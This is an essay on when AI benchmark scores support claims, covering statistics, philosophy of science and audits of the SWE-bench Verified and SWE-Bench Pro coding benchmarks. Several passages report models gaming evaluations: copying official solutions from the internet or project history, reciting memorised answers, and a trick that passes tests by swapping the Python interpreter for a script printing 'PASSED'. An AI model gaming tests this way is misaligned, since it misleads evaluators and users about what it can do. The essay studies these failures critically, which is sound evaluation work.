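# Validity of AI benchmarks that are tuned against, sparsely sampled or changed over time

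## What a benchmark score claims and what it depends on

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems, together with a procedure for running the systems on the tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Each task or question is called an item. MMLU, a well-known benchmark for language models, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice items. In SWE-bench, which tests coding systems, each item is a reported fault in a software project that the system has to repair.

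Researchers cite benchmark scores to show that a new method beats an older one, and company executives quote them to shareholders. Both groups take the scores as signs that a system can reason or write software. But a score records only how one system did on one set of items under one procedure, and any broader conclusion is an inference. That inference can be wrong when developers shape their systems around the test, when the test has few items or covers little of its field, or when the items or procedure change between results. How much each problem matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score.

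### The parts of a benchmark and the holdout method

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of what benchmark results can support, divides a benchmark into four parts: a problem to solve, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks systems. Its example is MNIST, a benchmark from 1998. The problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small grayscale image. The usual version has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, and the metric is the share of test images that a system labels correctly. Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept the leaderboard on his personal web page. In February 1999, the error rates listed there ranged from 12% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for a neural network. Current methods label about 99.87% of the images correctly, and researchers regard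 the benchmark as solved.

The most important step is splitting the data into a training set and a test set. A system that only stored its training images and their labels would make no mistakes on those images but might fail on a newly written digit. The holdout method therefore lets developers do anything with the training data but counts only the result on the test set, which is kept out of training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

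Bill Highleyman described many of the principles of benchmarking in a 1959 thesis on recognizing handwritten characters, and mailed his data to other researchers. The method became standard only in the late 1980s. By then, AI researchers had so often promised more than they delivered that funders had grown wary. The textbook chapter *Datasets* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan) describes how Charles Wayne, a program manager at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, responded by proposing stricter evaluation and having the national standards agency prepare shared speech data. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) says that no AI program without such evaluation could have won funding in America at the time. The arrangement later became known as the "common task framework". *50 Years of Data Science* (Donoho, 2017) lists its ingredients as a public training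 dataset, competitors who all work on the same prediction task, and a referee who runs each entry on test data that the competitors cannot see.

Benchmarks for language models typically supply only the test items. Developers train on huge collections of internet text that they choose themselves, so outsiders cannot control what a system was trained on before the test, and they usually do not know.

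### Score and expected score

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, each marked right or wrong, and a system gets 350 of them right. Its score is 350/500, or 70%. In general, for a system $f$ and a test set of $n$ items, where $x_i$ is the $i$-th item and $y_i$ its correct answer, the score is

$$\hat{S}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $s$ equals 1 if the system's answer counts as correct and 0 if it does not. Other scoring rules, with partial credit for instance, fit the same formula.

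Hardly anybody cares about those 500 items for their own sake. The quantity of interest is the expected score, the average the system would reach over the whole population of items from which the benchmark came:

$$S(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[s\big(f(X),\,Y\big)\big].$$

Here $P$ is the distribution that produces items and answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Nobody can observe $S(f)$, because that would take an endless supply of items. (Freiesleben and Zezulka write both formulas with errors in place of correct answers; for items marked right or wrong, the score is one minus the error rate.) The 70% is an estimate of the expected score, and it is a good one under three conditions:

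1. The test items are independent of the system. In particular, the developer did not train on them.
2. The items are independent draws from one unchanging distribution.
3. There are enough of them.

If all three hold, the law of large numbers implies that the score converges to the expected score as $n$ grows, and statistical theory gives a bound on how far apart the two are likely to be for any given $n$.

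Tuning against a benchmark breaks the first condition. Tuning here means any use of the benchmark's items, type of task or past scores to make or choose the systems that people later judge by it. The crudest form is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data. Suppose that 100 of the 500 items were in the training data, and that the system memorized all 100 and gets 250 of the other 400 right. Its score is still 350 out of 500, or 70%, but on the items it had not seen it gets only 62.5%. Tuning can also happen without contamination. A developer who builds twenty versions of a system, runs each on the test set and releases the one with the highest score has used the test items to choose the system. Some of that version's lead is probably luck with these particular items and will not carry over to others.

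A changing test violates the second condition. Suppose half of the 500 items come from an older, easier pool and half from a newer, harder one, and the system gets 200 of the 250 older items right and 150 of the 250 newer ones. The total is again 350, but 70% is the expected score only for an even mixture of the two pools, which may never occur again. The expected score is 80% for the older pool and 60% for the newer one. More often, the test changes between two results. If one system is tested in spring and another is tested on a revised version in autumn, their scores may differ because of the systems, the items, or a new procedure that allows more time or more attempts.

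Sparse sampling breaks the third condition. A system that gets 14 of 20 items right also scores 70%, but one with an expected score of only 50% would do at least that well about 6% of the time by luck. It would almost never get 350 or more of 500 that way. A large $n$ does not fix every kind of sparse sampling. Five hundred programming problems in one language may meet all three conditions for that language and still leave every other language untested. The estimate is then sound for that language but unsupported for programming as a whole.

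Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the three conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. The estimate remains usable when there is some dependence between the system and the test set, although the guaranteed margin of error may widen a great deal and the test may need many more items to compensate. A random sample from an actual, finite population can replace the idealized distribution. For data that arrive over time, constant statistical properties can be enough. The number of items needed depends on the claim. Distinguishing a system that scores 70% from one that scores 30% takes far fewer items than distinguishing 70% from 69%.

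### From a score to an ability

Most of the claims people care about go beyond the expected score. To handle such claims, Freiesleben and Zezulka draw on educational testing, in particular on the test theorist Michael Kane, who treats validity as a property of an interpretation of a score, not of the test itself. On this view, a measurement supports a conclusion only together with assumptions, which whoever draws the conclusion has to state and find evidence for. Applied to the 500-item example, their scheme gives a chain of claims, each of which needs everything above it and something more.

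| Claim | Step | What it needs in addition |
|---|---|---|
| The system got 70% of these 500 items right | None: this is the record | Correct marking and a correctly run test |
| It would get about 70% of fresh items right | Generalization | Independent items, one unchanging distribution, enough items |
| It would do about as well on similar tests | Extrapolation | Results that hold up across related problems and data; a metric that is informative about other metrics |
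| It has the ability | Conceptualization | A problem that captures the essentials of the task, data that represent its variety, a metric that reflects success at it |

Generalization is largely a matter of statistics, but extrapolation needs evidence from other tests, however many items the first test has. Freiesleben and Zezulka examine extrapolation from ImageNet, a benchmark in which systems assign photographs to 1,000 classes and which dominated research on image recognition in the 2010s. One group of researchers applied 16 systems trained on ImageNet to other image-classification tasks and found that they ranked in nearly the same order. Others built new image datasets as alternatives to ImageNet and found that accuracy dropped substantially while the ranking remained stable. Accuracy also drops sharply when the images are slightly corrupted. ImageNet results therefore extrapolate reasonably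 well as a ranking of systems, but poorly as a measure of how good any of them is.

Conceptualization concerns what the task is, so it depends more on argument than on further data. ImageNet gives each image a single label, although by one estimate about 20% of its images have several plausible ones. To allow for this, the competition counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a system's five guesses. For a picture labeled "miniature schnauzer", a system could therefore get full marks by guessing miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan, while a system that guessed two other breeds of schnauzer, a mailbox, a street sign and an Irish terrier would get none, even if the picture showed a dog on a street with all those things in it. The choice of classes is also lopsided. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan count 118 dog breeds among the 1,000 classes but only three classes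 of people (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). These problems don't make the scores wrong, but they limit how far the scores measure image classification.

With language models the last step is longer, because researchers want to attribute to them abilities that nobody can observe directly, such as legal reasoning or a grasp of other people's beliefs. Psychologists call such an ability a construct. Freiesleben and Zezulka add two requirements for attributing a construct to a model: a theory that defines the ability and how it relates to other abilities, and test items that represent the observable behavior the theory links to it. They think both requirements are much easier to state than to meet, and psychology's long experience with intelligence tests supports this view. Construct validity, which is the extent to which a test measures its construct, has a large literature.

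Kane compares the whole chain to a bridge of several spans, where one failed span may bring down the conclusion even if the others stand. In practice, people often draw the conclusion without checking each step. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) follows results on narrow coding benchmarks through a series of retellings, each understandable by itself, until a blog post announces that one country's models are "winning". That paper does accept a large and consistent benchmark gap as often a fair shorthand for a difference in capability when two systems are very far apart, such as a leading model and a small baseline. This is sensible, but most published comparisons are between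 close rivals.

Deciding to use a system is a further step. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that even a well-supported claim about an ability is not enough by itself to apply a benchmark result in practice. Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise treat decisions as a separate step with its own conditions. These include that the rule for acting on the scores reflects the real costs and benefits and treats different groups fairly.

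### Absolute scores, ranks and abilities

Three kinds of claim need separate treatment, because one can be true when another is false. A claim about an absolute score says how well a system does on the benchmark, for example that its expected score is about 70%. A claim about rank says that one system is better than another. A claim about an ability goes beyond the benchmark, for example that a system can program.

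Suppose a second system gets 320 of the 500 items right, or 64%. If the test is ten points easier for both systems than the problems people meet at work, both scores are too high, but the order is still correct. If instead the first system had memorized 100 items, as in the earlier example, and the second had seen none, the first would get 62.5% on fresh items and the second about 64%, so the leaderboard would rank them in the wrong order. A distortion that affects all systems equally makes their absolute scores inaccurate but doesn't change their ranks, whereas an uneven distortion can make both wrong.

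On real benchmarks, the ranking of systems can hold up when their scores do not, and the reverse also happens. When researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points but the ranking hardly changed. In the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, the ranking was unstable. Competitors submitted 160 models that used survey data to predict outcomes for American 15-year-olds, including their school grades and whether their households had suffered material hardship. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models scored 0.19 for grades and 0.23 for hardship. When the organizers resampled the test data, a different model came first for grades in more than half of the resamples. The winner thus depended partly on chance in the sampling, but the finding that every model predicted poorly was secure. In Freiesleben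 and Zezulka's judgment, the results did not support the most ambitious conclusion, that life outcomes are unpredictable in principle, because 4,242 families is a small sample for 12,942 recorded variables and the survey had missed important factors, such as one girl's strong support network outside her immediate family.

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, to find the better of two designs, and as a certificate, to decide whether a system is ready. Developers who use it the first way need only the ranking to be correct, but a regulator who uses it the second way needs the score itself to be meaningful. Koyejo attributes much of the dispute over whether benchmarks are "broken" to critics attacking the second use while researchers defend the first. Koyejo adds that rankings can be unreliable too. For example, support vector machines were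 competitive with neural networks on the handwritten-digit benchmarks of the 1990s, which was one reason interest in neural networks faded. Neural networks proved clearly superior only on later, larger benchmarks such as ImageNet.

Hardt argues that benchmarks have been useful to science mainly because of the rankings they produce. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay with the same title as the book, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statistics textbooks advise researchers to keep the test set locked away until the very end. Machine-learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet and ran systems on them repeatedly; more than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. According to the theory of the three conditions, this should have made the scores worthless. The field still made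 enormous progress, which Hardt explains by the fact that the order of systems carries over from one dataset to another to a surprising degree, although the absolute scores do not.

The argument relies partly on hindsight, as Hardt acknowledges, and we can't compare the history of machine learning with one that had no benchmarks. Donoho observes that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the common task framework systematically. This could be because benchmarks drove the progress, or because some problems were easier both to score and to solve. The evidence that rankings carry over is stronger because researchers have tested this directly, but most of it comes from image classification, where everyone trained on the same data.

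Hardt does not expect that stability to carry over to language models. Some models have been trained on far more material resembling the test than others, so a worse model may score higher just because of that training. Many current benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, where adding a few weak systems to the comparison can change the order of the leading ones.

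## When a score can refute a claim about a model

People also use benchmark scores to show that a claim is wrong, for example that a company has oversold its system or a skeptic has underrated it. The philosopher Karl Popper thought refuting claims was a better use of evidence than confirming them. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he pointed out that no number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but a single black swan disproves it. On his account, a theory is scientific only if it rules out some observable event, and scientists test it by looking for that event. A statement that something exists, such as a black swan, rules out no observation, because there may be one somewhere nobody has looked, however many white swans people have counted.

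AI researchers seldom work in the way Popper described. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that they mostly start from a reproducible baseline and explore from there, rather than stating a prediction to confirm or falsify. The claims that scores are supposed to settle often come later, in product announcements and public arguments, and whether any score could refute them depends on how they are worded.

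### Which claims a score can refute

| Claim | What it amounts to | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do X | There is some way of running it in which it does X | Only failure in every possible way of running it |
| The system cannot do X | There is no way of running it in which it does X | One sound success |
| The system never does X | It does not do X in any run | One run in which it does X |
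| The system is better than Y | Its expected score is higher, for stated tasks and a stated procedure | Scores that would be very improbable if this were true |

A low score does not refute the claim that a model can do a task, because it records what happened under one prompt, with one set of tools and one time limit. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revised benchmark in which systems repair or extend real software, reports results for the model Inkling in three scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that lets a model read files and run commands. Inkling solved 84.1% of the 642 tasks in one scaffold, 89.9% in another and 91.6% in the third. Someone who saw only the first two results might have concluded that Inkling could not reach 90%. For two other models, the choice of scaffold changed the score by less than two points, so a low score is a reason to check for a poor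 setup but not to assume one.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a benchmark's tests. METR declined to conclude that the systems were incapable of acceptable work, because each had one attempt and no feedback, and better prompting might have removed many of the faults.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) is less cautious. It contrasts scores above 70% on one coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, with roughly 23% on its successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It calls the difference between contaminated and contamination-resistant testing striking, although it concedes that the newer tasks were also harder. Eight months after the 23% result, the best systems, which were newer, scored 80.3% on the same public tasks. The later score shows that 23% was not a limit on what such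 systems can do, though it does not show that the older systems could have done better.

A claim of ability becomes refutable once it includes specific conditions. For example, a low score can contradict the claim that "in this scaffold, with 50 minutes and one attempt per task, the system solves at least 75% of tasks like these." Such a claim is also closer to what a buyer wants to know.

One success is enough to refute a claim that a model cannot do a task, provided that the task was really done and the model did it. Dan and colleagues describe how a program could pass the original version of SWE-Bench Pro without editing any of the software, by replacing the Python interpreter with a script that printed the word "PASSED". They also report that one leading model copied the official solution word for word from the internet on 351 tasks that it had supposedly solved. With the site blocked,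 the model still solved 237 of them. Its original successes on the other 114 don't refute a claim that it cannot do those tasks.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on unsolved mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them for errors within a day. Those three are no evidence against the claim that AI cannot solve unsolved problems, but a single correct solution among the other 719 would disprove it. Popper added that a one-off event should not overturn a theory unless others can reproduce the effect. This matters for multiple-choice tests because a system that knows nothing gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time by guessing.

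How much a success refutes also depends on what "X" is. A correct repair of one fault in Django, a widely used web framework, disproves the claim that no AI system can repair Django, but it doesn't show whether a system could maintain Django for a year.

"Never" has the same logical form as "cannot" and is common in safety claims, such as that a system never deletes files without permission. One bad run refutes such a claim, but no number of good runs can prove it. A claim that one system is better than another concerns averages, so no single item can contradict it. Popper acknowledged that no result strictly contradicts a statistical claim, because improbable things happen, and suggested that scientists agree to treat a sufficiently improbable result as a refutation.

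### Severity

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has turned this suggestion into a measure. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that a good result supports a claim only if the test would probably have gone worse had the claim been false. The severity with which a claim has passed is the probability of a worse result if the claim were false.

Take again the system that gets 350 of 500 items right, and the claim that its expected score exceeds 65%. If the claim is false, the expected score is 65% or less. The hardest case to catch is exactly 65%, so the severity is the probability that a system with an expected score of 65% would have scored below 70%. For a threshold $s_0$ in general,

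$$\mathrm{SEV}(S > s_0) = P\big(\hat{S} < 0.70 \,;\, S = s_0\big) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.70 - s_0}{\sqrt{s_0(1-s_0)/500}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. At 65%, the standard deviation of the score is 2.13 percentage points. The observed 70% lies 2.34 standard deviations higher, which gives a severity of about 0.99. For the bolder claim that the expected score exceeds 68%, the observed score is only 0.96 standard deviations above the threshold, and the severity is about 0.83.

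Suppose the developer had built 20 equally good variants with independent errors and reported only the best one. "A worse result" then means that all 20 variants would have scored below 70%. The severity for the 65% claim is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 0.82, and it is much lower for the 68% claim.

| Claim about the expected score | One system tested | Best of 20 reported |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds 60% | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
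| Exceeds 65% | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Exceeds 68% | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Exceeds 70% | 0.50 | below 0.001 |

The same 350 correct answers can therefore be strong or worthless evidence, depending on how the developer got them and how much someone wants to conclude from them. Severity describes how good the test was at catching one particular error, not the probability that a claim is true.

The same calculation can refute a claim. If a model was advertised as having an expected score of at least 75%, then 350 out of 500 refutes that, because the claim that its expected score is below 75% passes with a severity of about 0.995. The claim that the model is better than the second system, which got 320 right, has a severity of about 0.98 if their errors are independent. After 500 runs without an incident, the claim that incidents occur in fewer than 1% of runs has a severity of 0.99, but the claim that they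 occur in fewer than 0.1% has a severity of only 0.39. The claim that incidents never occur has a severity of zero, however many runs are free of incidents.

All these figures hold only if the test worked as intended. If the system had memorized 100 of the 500 items and had an expected score of 65% on the other 400, it would get about 360 right on average. The probability of it getting fewer than 350 right would be only about 0.15, so the severity for the 65% claim would fall from 0.99 to about 0.15.

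### The assumptions behind a test

The physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge in 1951. A hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with other assumptions. An astronomer who predicts where a planet will appear relies on a theory of gravity and on assumptions about the telescope, the atmosphere and the absence of other large bodies nearby. If the planet is somewhere else, at least one of these is false, but the astronomer cannot tell which by logic alone.

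For a benchmark, let $C$ be the claim about the system and $E$ the score that the claim leads people to expect. Three auxiliary assumptions connect them: that somebody could solve the tasks from the information given ($A_1$), that the grader accepts correct solutions and only those ($A_2$), and that the system has not seen the answers ($A_3$). Then

$$(C \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge A_3) \Rightarrow E, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \neg E \Rightarrow (\neg C \vee \neg A_1 \vee \neg A_2 \vee \neg A_3).$$

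An unexpected score shows that the claim about the model or an assumption about the benchmark is wrong, but not which. Impossible tasks and overly strict graders lower scores, so they could wrongly suggest that a system is worse than its developer claimed. Lenient graders and leaked answers raise scores, so they could wrongly suggest that a system is better than a skeptic claimed.

Faulty items can distort a score as much as memorization can. If 80 of the 500 items reject every correct answer, the system that got 350 right scored 83% on the 420 gradable items. In that case the advertised 75% was true, and the refutation that appeared to have a severity of 0.995 had almost none.

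Defenders of a claim could abuse this by blaming the test after every bad result. But people can check the assumptions independently of the disputed claim, and since 2024 several groups have done so for the two best-known coding benchmarks.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a system can fix bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The system gets a bug report and the project's code from before the developers fixed the bug. The grader then runs hidden tests, most of which the developers wrote to check their own fix. Some tests must fail before the system's change and pass after it, and others check that everything else still works.

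Developers write such tests to check one particular repair, so the tests may reject other repairs that work equally well. OpenAI therefore paid 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each task, and released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Scores on this benchmark became standard in announcements of new models.

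In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. The remaining tasks may have been too hard for the models, or the tasks themselves may have been faulty. To find out, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in their tests or description.

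In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required solutions to match details of the original fix. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type annotations. Its tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a system that solved the problem with a function of any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other problems.

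OpenAI also looked for memorized answers. The first hint was that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company thought nearly impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. To test systematically for memorization, OpenAI gave another model, GPT-5, each task's description, official solution and tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to elicit as much as it could from GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, while a judge model rated how much new, task-specific detail they produced. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer.

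All three models could reproduce official solutions or exact wording for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini recited details of the task's description and repair. These cases refute the assumption that the models had never seen the answers, because one clear case of recall is enough. They do not show how much of any score came from memory, and OpenAI did not estimate this share.

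The two kinds of fault interact. A system that has seen the official fix knows the unstated name that the tests require, so an unfair task can become a test of memory. The test is imperfect, though, because a system that supplies an unstated detail may have remembered it, guessed it or worked it out from the surrounding code, as Aggarwal and Hu (2026) note in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. When it checked for memorization, OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model had recited a complete solution.

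### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The data company Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro to be harder. Its 731 public tasks come from 11 projects in several programming languages and often require changes to several files. Each task has a written list of requirements to avoid unstated details. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026, five months after the recommendation, the company published a second audit. An automated filter examined all 731 tasks, including the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 as suspicious. Two separate reviews covered those 286. In one, AI agents investigated each task in its software environment, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task, forming their own opinions before consulting the automated analysis. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports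 200 broken tasks from the first review (27.4% of the public set) and 249 from the second (34.1%). The company summarized this as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

Both percentages count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound because nobody reviewed them. The result therefore could not have been higher than 39%, the share of tasks that were flagged.

Unlike in the first audit, OpenAI also counted tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Some tests were again too strict, and some descriptions contradicted the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two.

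Systems can therefore pass some of the tasks called broken. If 27.4% of the tasks had been impossible, no system could have scored more than 72.6%, but the best one scored 80.3%. That system must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the first review called broken, and at least 105 of the 249 on the engineers' list. A system can pass such a task if the tests are weak, if it guesses the missing detail or if it has found the answer somewhere.

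Dan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that faulty tasks were causing failures that looked like a lack of ability. They repaired SWE-Bench Pro by adding missing information to the instructions, leaving the hidden tests almost unchanged. One task concerned software that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When the software could not read an application's name, the tests required `Sample`, but the original instructions led systems to answer `Sample.app`. No system had passed, but all five in the comparison did once they added an instruction to drop the ending. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every earlier configuration had failed 18, and all the leading systems now solve 15. In Duhem's terms, the repairs changed an auxiliary assumption and removed the unexpected result.

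To check that the edited instructions were sufficient, the team had a second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, solve each of these tasks from the new text alone. On the final set of 642 tasks, the official solution passes every task, an empty answer fails every task, and at least one leading system has solved each one. The best system, Claude Opus 5, solves 99.4%. These results indicate that the tasks are solvable, but the third assumption remains open. The official solutions were public before the models were trained, so a model may reproduce them from memory even when the internet is blocked during the test.

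### Why 59.4% is not the benchmark's fault rate

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported in February that at least 59.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, but that figure applies only to the 138 tasks that o3 often failed. If it applied to the whole benchmark, 297 tasks would be faulty and only 203 sound, yet the best system was passing about 404 at the time.

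*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that 59.4% of the 138 examined tasks is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. This is a lower limit on the benchmark's error rate, because the other 362 tasks were not examined. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, had put the error rate at 5–10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

Aggarwal and Hu, at Purdue University, examined all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For each task, they asked two language models from different companies whether the tests would pass every reasonable repair a competent developer might write from the description. They counted a task as too strict if both models answered no. On tasks that earlier evidence had already settled, this method caught 89% of those known to be too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of those known to be fine. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%, and correcting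 for the two error rates barely changes that estimate. But the known cases were clear, so the method may do worse on borderline tasks.

Their results also show why OpenAI's sample gave such a high figure. The method flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the leaderboard's 30 best submissions had solved, but 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of them had solved. Tasks that reject correct answers are concentrated among those that submissions rarely solve, and OpenAI had drawn its sample from that group.

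Sampling only failures also distorts any correction to the scores. A grader can reject correct work or accept wrong work, but an audit of failures can find only the first kind of error, so every correction raises the score.

A small audit of SWE-Bench Pro by the startup Datacurve measured both kinds of grading error. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Datacurve picked 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each and had a language model judge the solutions. The benchmark's grader rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. VentureBeat also gives a combined error rate of about a third, which fits only if both figures are shares of all attempts. On that reading, the grader understated the systems' success rate by 15.5 percentage points. An audit of only the failures would have put the understatement at 24 points.

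The corrections for SWE-bench Verified also move scores in opposite directions. Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests of the flagged tasks and then regraded 2,186 rejected solutions, of which 61% passed. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% passed, so part of the effect comes from making a test easier. In a fairer comparison, they gave the model the same instructions for both groups and allowed it to leave tests unchanged. It changed none of the unflagged tests, while 49% of the rejected solutions to flagged tasks passed. But the model was also one of the two judges, so its decisions partly repeat the earlier verdict. Counting all the newly accepted solutions would give each of the 30 best submissions 33 to 60 more tasks, or up to 12 percentage points, and would change the rank of 28 of them. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper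 limits because a looser test may accept incorrect solutions.

They also cite SWE-ABS, which strengthened the tests instead. About 20% of previously passing solutions then failed, and all 30 submissions changed rank. An absolute score on this benchmark can therefore be off by many points in either direction, and a difference of a few places on the leaderboard means little.

METR's study also started from changes that had passed the automatic grader. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. To account for inconsistency in the maintainers' judgments, METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had once accepted, and they accepted only 68% of these. After METR adjusted for that baseline, the automatic grader's scores averaged 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance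 rates. Some of the rejected changes did not work or broke other code, but others were only badly written, and the benchmark was never presented as a test of code quality.

METR also checked some failures and found that the grader had rejected valid work on only one of 27 tasks. This rate is much lower than OpenAI's 59.4%, but METR's sample came from a broader range of tasks, and with one case in 27 the true rate could be as high as 19%.

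An audit of failures can also favor the systems whose failures it examines. To find faulty tasks for SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues relied partly on failed runs by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, both of which are in the final ranking. A task that was unfair to one of these models was therefore more likely to be repaired than one that was unfair only to a rival. GPT-5.6 came sixth, so the advantage cannot have been overwhelming. But Opus 5 came first with four failed tasks to the runner-up's six, and a few repairs could produce that difference.

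### Judging one's own yardstick

OpenAI sells some of the systems that these benchmarks rank, so it had an interest in the outcome of both audits. The Decoder pointed out in February that calling a benchmark contaminated casts doubt on rivals' scores, especially those of open-source models. In July, the timing of the withdrawal drew criticism. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* noted that it coincided with the release of a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), an article on the Chinese web portal Sina (新浪网), relayed complaints that OpenAI had turned against SWE-Bench Pro just after Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's company, overtook GPT-5.5 on it.

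A motive is a reason to want an audit that others can check, though it does not make the audit wrong. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI made this hard by publishing its findings from both audits without giving its verdict on each task. Outsiders can compare their totals with OpenAI's but cannot see whether they would reject the same tasks.

The totals are credible. Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro for overly strict tests alone. Nobody knows how often the method raises false alarms on that benchmark, and some of the cases they used to validate it came from OpenAI's own 2024 review, so the study is not entirely independent.

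Scale AI's evidence is harder to dismiss because the company made SWE-Bench Pro and had good reason to defend it. For the V2 revision, a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89, two thirds in total. In 228 of the repaired tasks, however, the main problem was in the grading scripts or the software environment, so this share is not a fault rate either. Excluding that whole category and a few miscellaneous cases leaves 212 tasks, or 29% of the original set, with faulty instructions or tests. That is very close to OpenAI's estimate, even though the two groups defined and counted faults differently.

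The suspicion about timing is also weaker than it looks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI systems, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June, about three weeks before OpenAI's withdrawal, because some models had copied the official solution from the project's stored history. Datacurve had found the same problem in May. Two Claude models had looked up the solution in the history in more than 12% of their reviewed runs, and these lookups accounted for 18% of one model's passes and 25% of the other's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this.

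This kind of error affects ranks more than a faulty test that treats everyone alike. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and passed a Claude-based rival at 73. OpenAI did benefit from the benchmark's removal, then, but an outside firm had already made that decision for a reason that anyone could verify. (Datacurve has a commercial interest of its own in seeing its benchmark adopted.)

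### When replacing a benchmark is evasion

Popper worried that people could protect any theory by blaming the instruments. Imre Lakatos replied in 1970 that scientists do this all the time and are often right to. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and blamed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They also blamed an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, for deviations in Mercury's path, but nobody ever found it.

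Lakatos described a research program as a hard core of ideas that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust. An adjustment is progressive if it leads to new predictions, some of which come true. A program degenerates when its adjustments only explain away the latest failure.

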